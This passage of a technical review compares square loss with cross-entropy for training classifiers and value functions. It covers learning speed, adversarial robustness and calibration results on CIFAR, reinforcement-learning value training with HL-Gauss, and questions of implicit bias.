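The extra factor $p(1-p)$ comes from the slope of the softmax. At the start it is about $1/K$, so the square loss's gradient is weakest when the classifier is least sure of the right answer. Under all three losses in the table, the classifier learns more frequent classes sooner. Each entry is the time, in units of $1/\pi_i$, for $p$ to reach one half, or for the correct output to reach one half when there is no softmax.

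| Classes $K$ | Cross-entropy | Square loss after softmax | Square loss on raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 1,020 | 0.35 |
| 50,000 | 11.8 | 50,000 | 0.35 |

The last column assumes a loss summed over the classes. Hui and Belkin divide this sum by $K$, which lengthens the times in that column by a factor of $K$ unless the learning rate is also multiplied by $K$.

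The softmax also slows the end of training. The remaining error $1-p$ falls like $1/\sqrt t$ under the square loss and like $1/t$ under cross-entropy. The square-loss rate agrees with the attention model of Gonon and colleagues, where the scores grew like $\tfrac12 \log t$.

These times describe confidence, not accuracy, because in this model the correct class has the highest score as soon as training starts, under any of the three losses. Differences in accuracy could appear when the inputs are noisy, but Tsiolis and colleagues analyse the square loss only for noiseless inputs. In their experiment on ImageNet features, which used only cross-entropy, the rarer classes took somewhat longer to learn than the theory predicts.

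The optimiser also matters. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show that gradient descent learns rare words slowly even under cross-entropy. They prove for a linear model that sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, avoids this slowdown. Adam's updates also depend little on the size of the gradient, so Adam would probably reduce the square loss's disadvantage.

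### Robustness and calibration

*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five runs per setting. The square loss used simplex coding, where the labels are evenly spread points on a sphere, like the class means in neural collapse. Cross-entropy was more accurate with ResNets, by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100, while the square loss was more accurate with Wide ResNets, by 1.1 and 1.8 points.

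They also attacked the networks by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. The results for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, square loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| PGD, which follows the gradient to find a damaging change | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks | 0.3% | 5.4% |

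At twice the attack strength, AutoAttack reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero, so most of the apparent robustness under PGD probably comes from PGD being a weak attack. The square loss had a more credible advantage of about three points when Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet on attacked images and tested it with AutoAttack.

The square loss also gave better calibrated networks. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.010 with the square loss and 0.028 with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 0.068 and 0.094. The networks trained with cross-entropy were overconfident, as one would expect, since that loss keeps raising the scores of examples the network already classifies correctly.

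Hu and colleagues explain the difference differently. Under cross-entropy, the ideal output goes to infinity as a label becomes certain, and a network of limited size cannot produce it. This would make the network too cautious about near-certain labels, but they measured the opposite. Their theorems on calibration and on the distance between the data and the decision boundary also cover only very wide networks in the kernel regime.

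### Language models and value functions

There is little direct evidence from large language models. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.966 during training between cross-entropy and the Brier score, which is the square loss after a softmax with its sign reversed. The two measures therefore rank models almost identically, but this doesn't establish that training on the Brier score would produce equally good models. The analysis by Tsiolis and colleagues suggests that training with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would start very slowly under plain gradient descent.

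In reinforcement learning, cross-entropy has outperformed the square loss, even though the problem is regression. A value function predicts how much reward an agent will collect from a given situation, and is usually trained with the square loss. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divided the range of values into bins and used cross-entropy to train the network to predict a probability for each bin. Their method, HL-Gauss, used a narrow bell curve around the true value as the target and the average over the bins as the prediction. Performance rose by 40% on a Wordle task and 67% on robotic manipulation, and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 when one network learned many Atari games. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* later used cross-entropy to train large value models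 on more than 280 tasks.

*Start Classifying* (2026) tests the same idea in training language models to solve mathematics problems, where the value function estimates the chance that a partial solution will succeed. The scores are averages over five sets of competition problems for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Loss for the value function | Average score |
|---|---|
| Square loss | 15.88 |
| Cross-entropy, two bins (success or failure) | 15.50 |
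| Cross-entropy, all the target in one bin | 14.86 |
| Cross-entropy, target split between two neighbouring bins | 17.55 |
| Cross-entropy, HL-Gauss | 18.74 |

Two of the four versions of cross-entropy did worse than the square loss, so the shape of the target matters at least as much as the choice of loss. HL-Gauss also gave better calibrated values than the square loss, which overestimated the chance of success. As a result, on one set of problems, training with the square loss penalised failures 2.6 times as strongly as it rewarded successes. With HL-Gauss, the penalties and rewards were about equally strong.

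Max-margin theory explains little about these gains, for two reasons. When a target is spread over several bins, cross-entropy reaches its minimum at finite scores. And because the same partial solution can lead to success or failure, no value function fits every outcome exactly.

Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a statistical explanation instead. They prove that when the best policy earns almost the maximum reward, choosing actions from a value function trained with cross-entropy on $n$ examples loses reward of order $1/n$. On similar problems, the square loss can leave an average prediction error of order $1/\sqrt n$ because it gives too much weight to rare situations with noisy rewards. Cross-entropy could also do better in a small linear test of balancing a pendulum.

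Stewart, Bach and colleagues (2022), in *Regression as Classification*, propose implicit bias as part of the explanation. For two-layer ReLU networks on one-dimensional data, their theory indicates that the regression and classification versions of a problem can lead to very different hidden features. They suggest that the features needed for the square loss may be harder to learn.

### What accuracy can show about implicit bias

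Two losses can reach similar accuracy while selecting different solutions. ResNet-50 reached 76.2% and 76.1% on ImageNet with the two losses, but the two networks could disagree on anywhere from 0.1% to 47.7% of the images. A difference in accuracy is also hard to attribute to the loss alone, because Hui and Belkin's networks also differed in learning rate, number of epochs and sometimes label scale.

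The training conditions also differ greatly from those the theorems assume. Early stopping ends a run long before the weights reach a limiting direction, and in diagonal networks reaching it could require a loss as low as $10^{-89}$. Weight decay reduces the influence of the starting weights under both losses, and normalisation layers change how the size of the weights affects the output. The benchmark results therefore neither confirm nor refute the asymptotic theorems.

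The variation between runs is similarly hard to interpret. Hui and Belkin found that, on most tasks, accuracy varied less between random starts under the square loss than under cross-entropy, although in theory the starting weights should matter more under the square loss. Both can be true because different solutions can have the same accuracy, and ordinary random starts all have about the same scale.

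Good accuracy with the square loss can also have explanations that do not involve the training algorithm. Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, study networks that minimise the square loss with a penalty on the weights. They prove that if the probability of a label given the input is never close to 1/2 and varies smoothly enough, the error of these networks approaches the best possible error faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The result holds for the minimiser regardless of how training finds it.

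Experiments on implicit bias would have to measure the solutions themselves, ideally without weight decay or early stopping:

- **Margins.** Recording the whole distribution of margins during training would show how far each network has moved toward its predicted pattern, which is equal margins only under the square loss. The two-class CIFAR-10 runs of Xu and colleagues did this, but only for the square loss.
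- **Norms.** The distance travelled from the start, relative to the norm of the weights, would show whether the network is closer to the kernel or the rich regime.
- **Distance between solutions from the same start.** One could train both losses from identical weights with the same order of batches, then compare the directions of the weights and count the test examples on which the predictions differ. Two runs with the same loss and different batch orders would give the baseline. Repeating the experiment from several starting scales would test whether the starting weights matter less under cross-entropy as the training loss falls.
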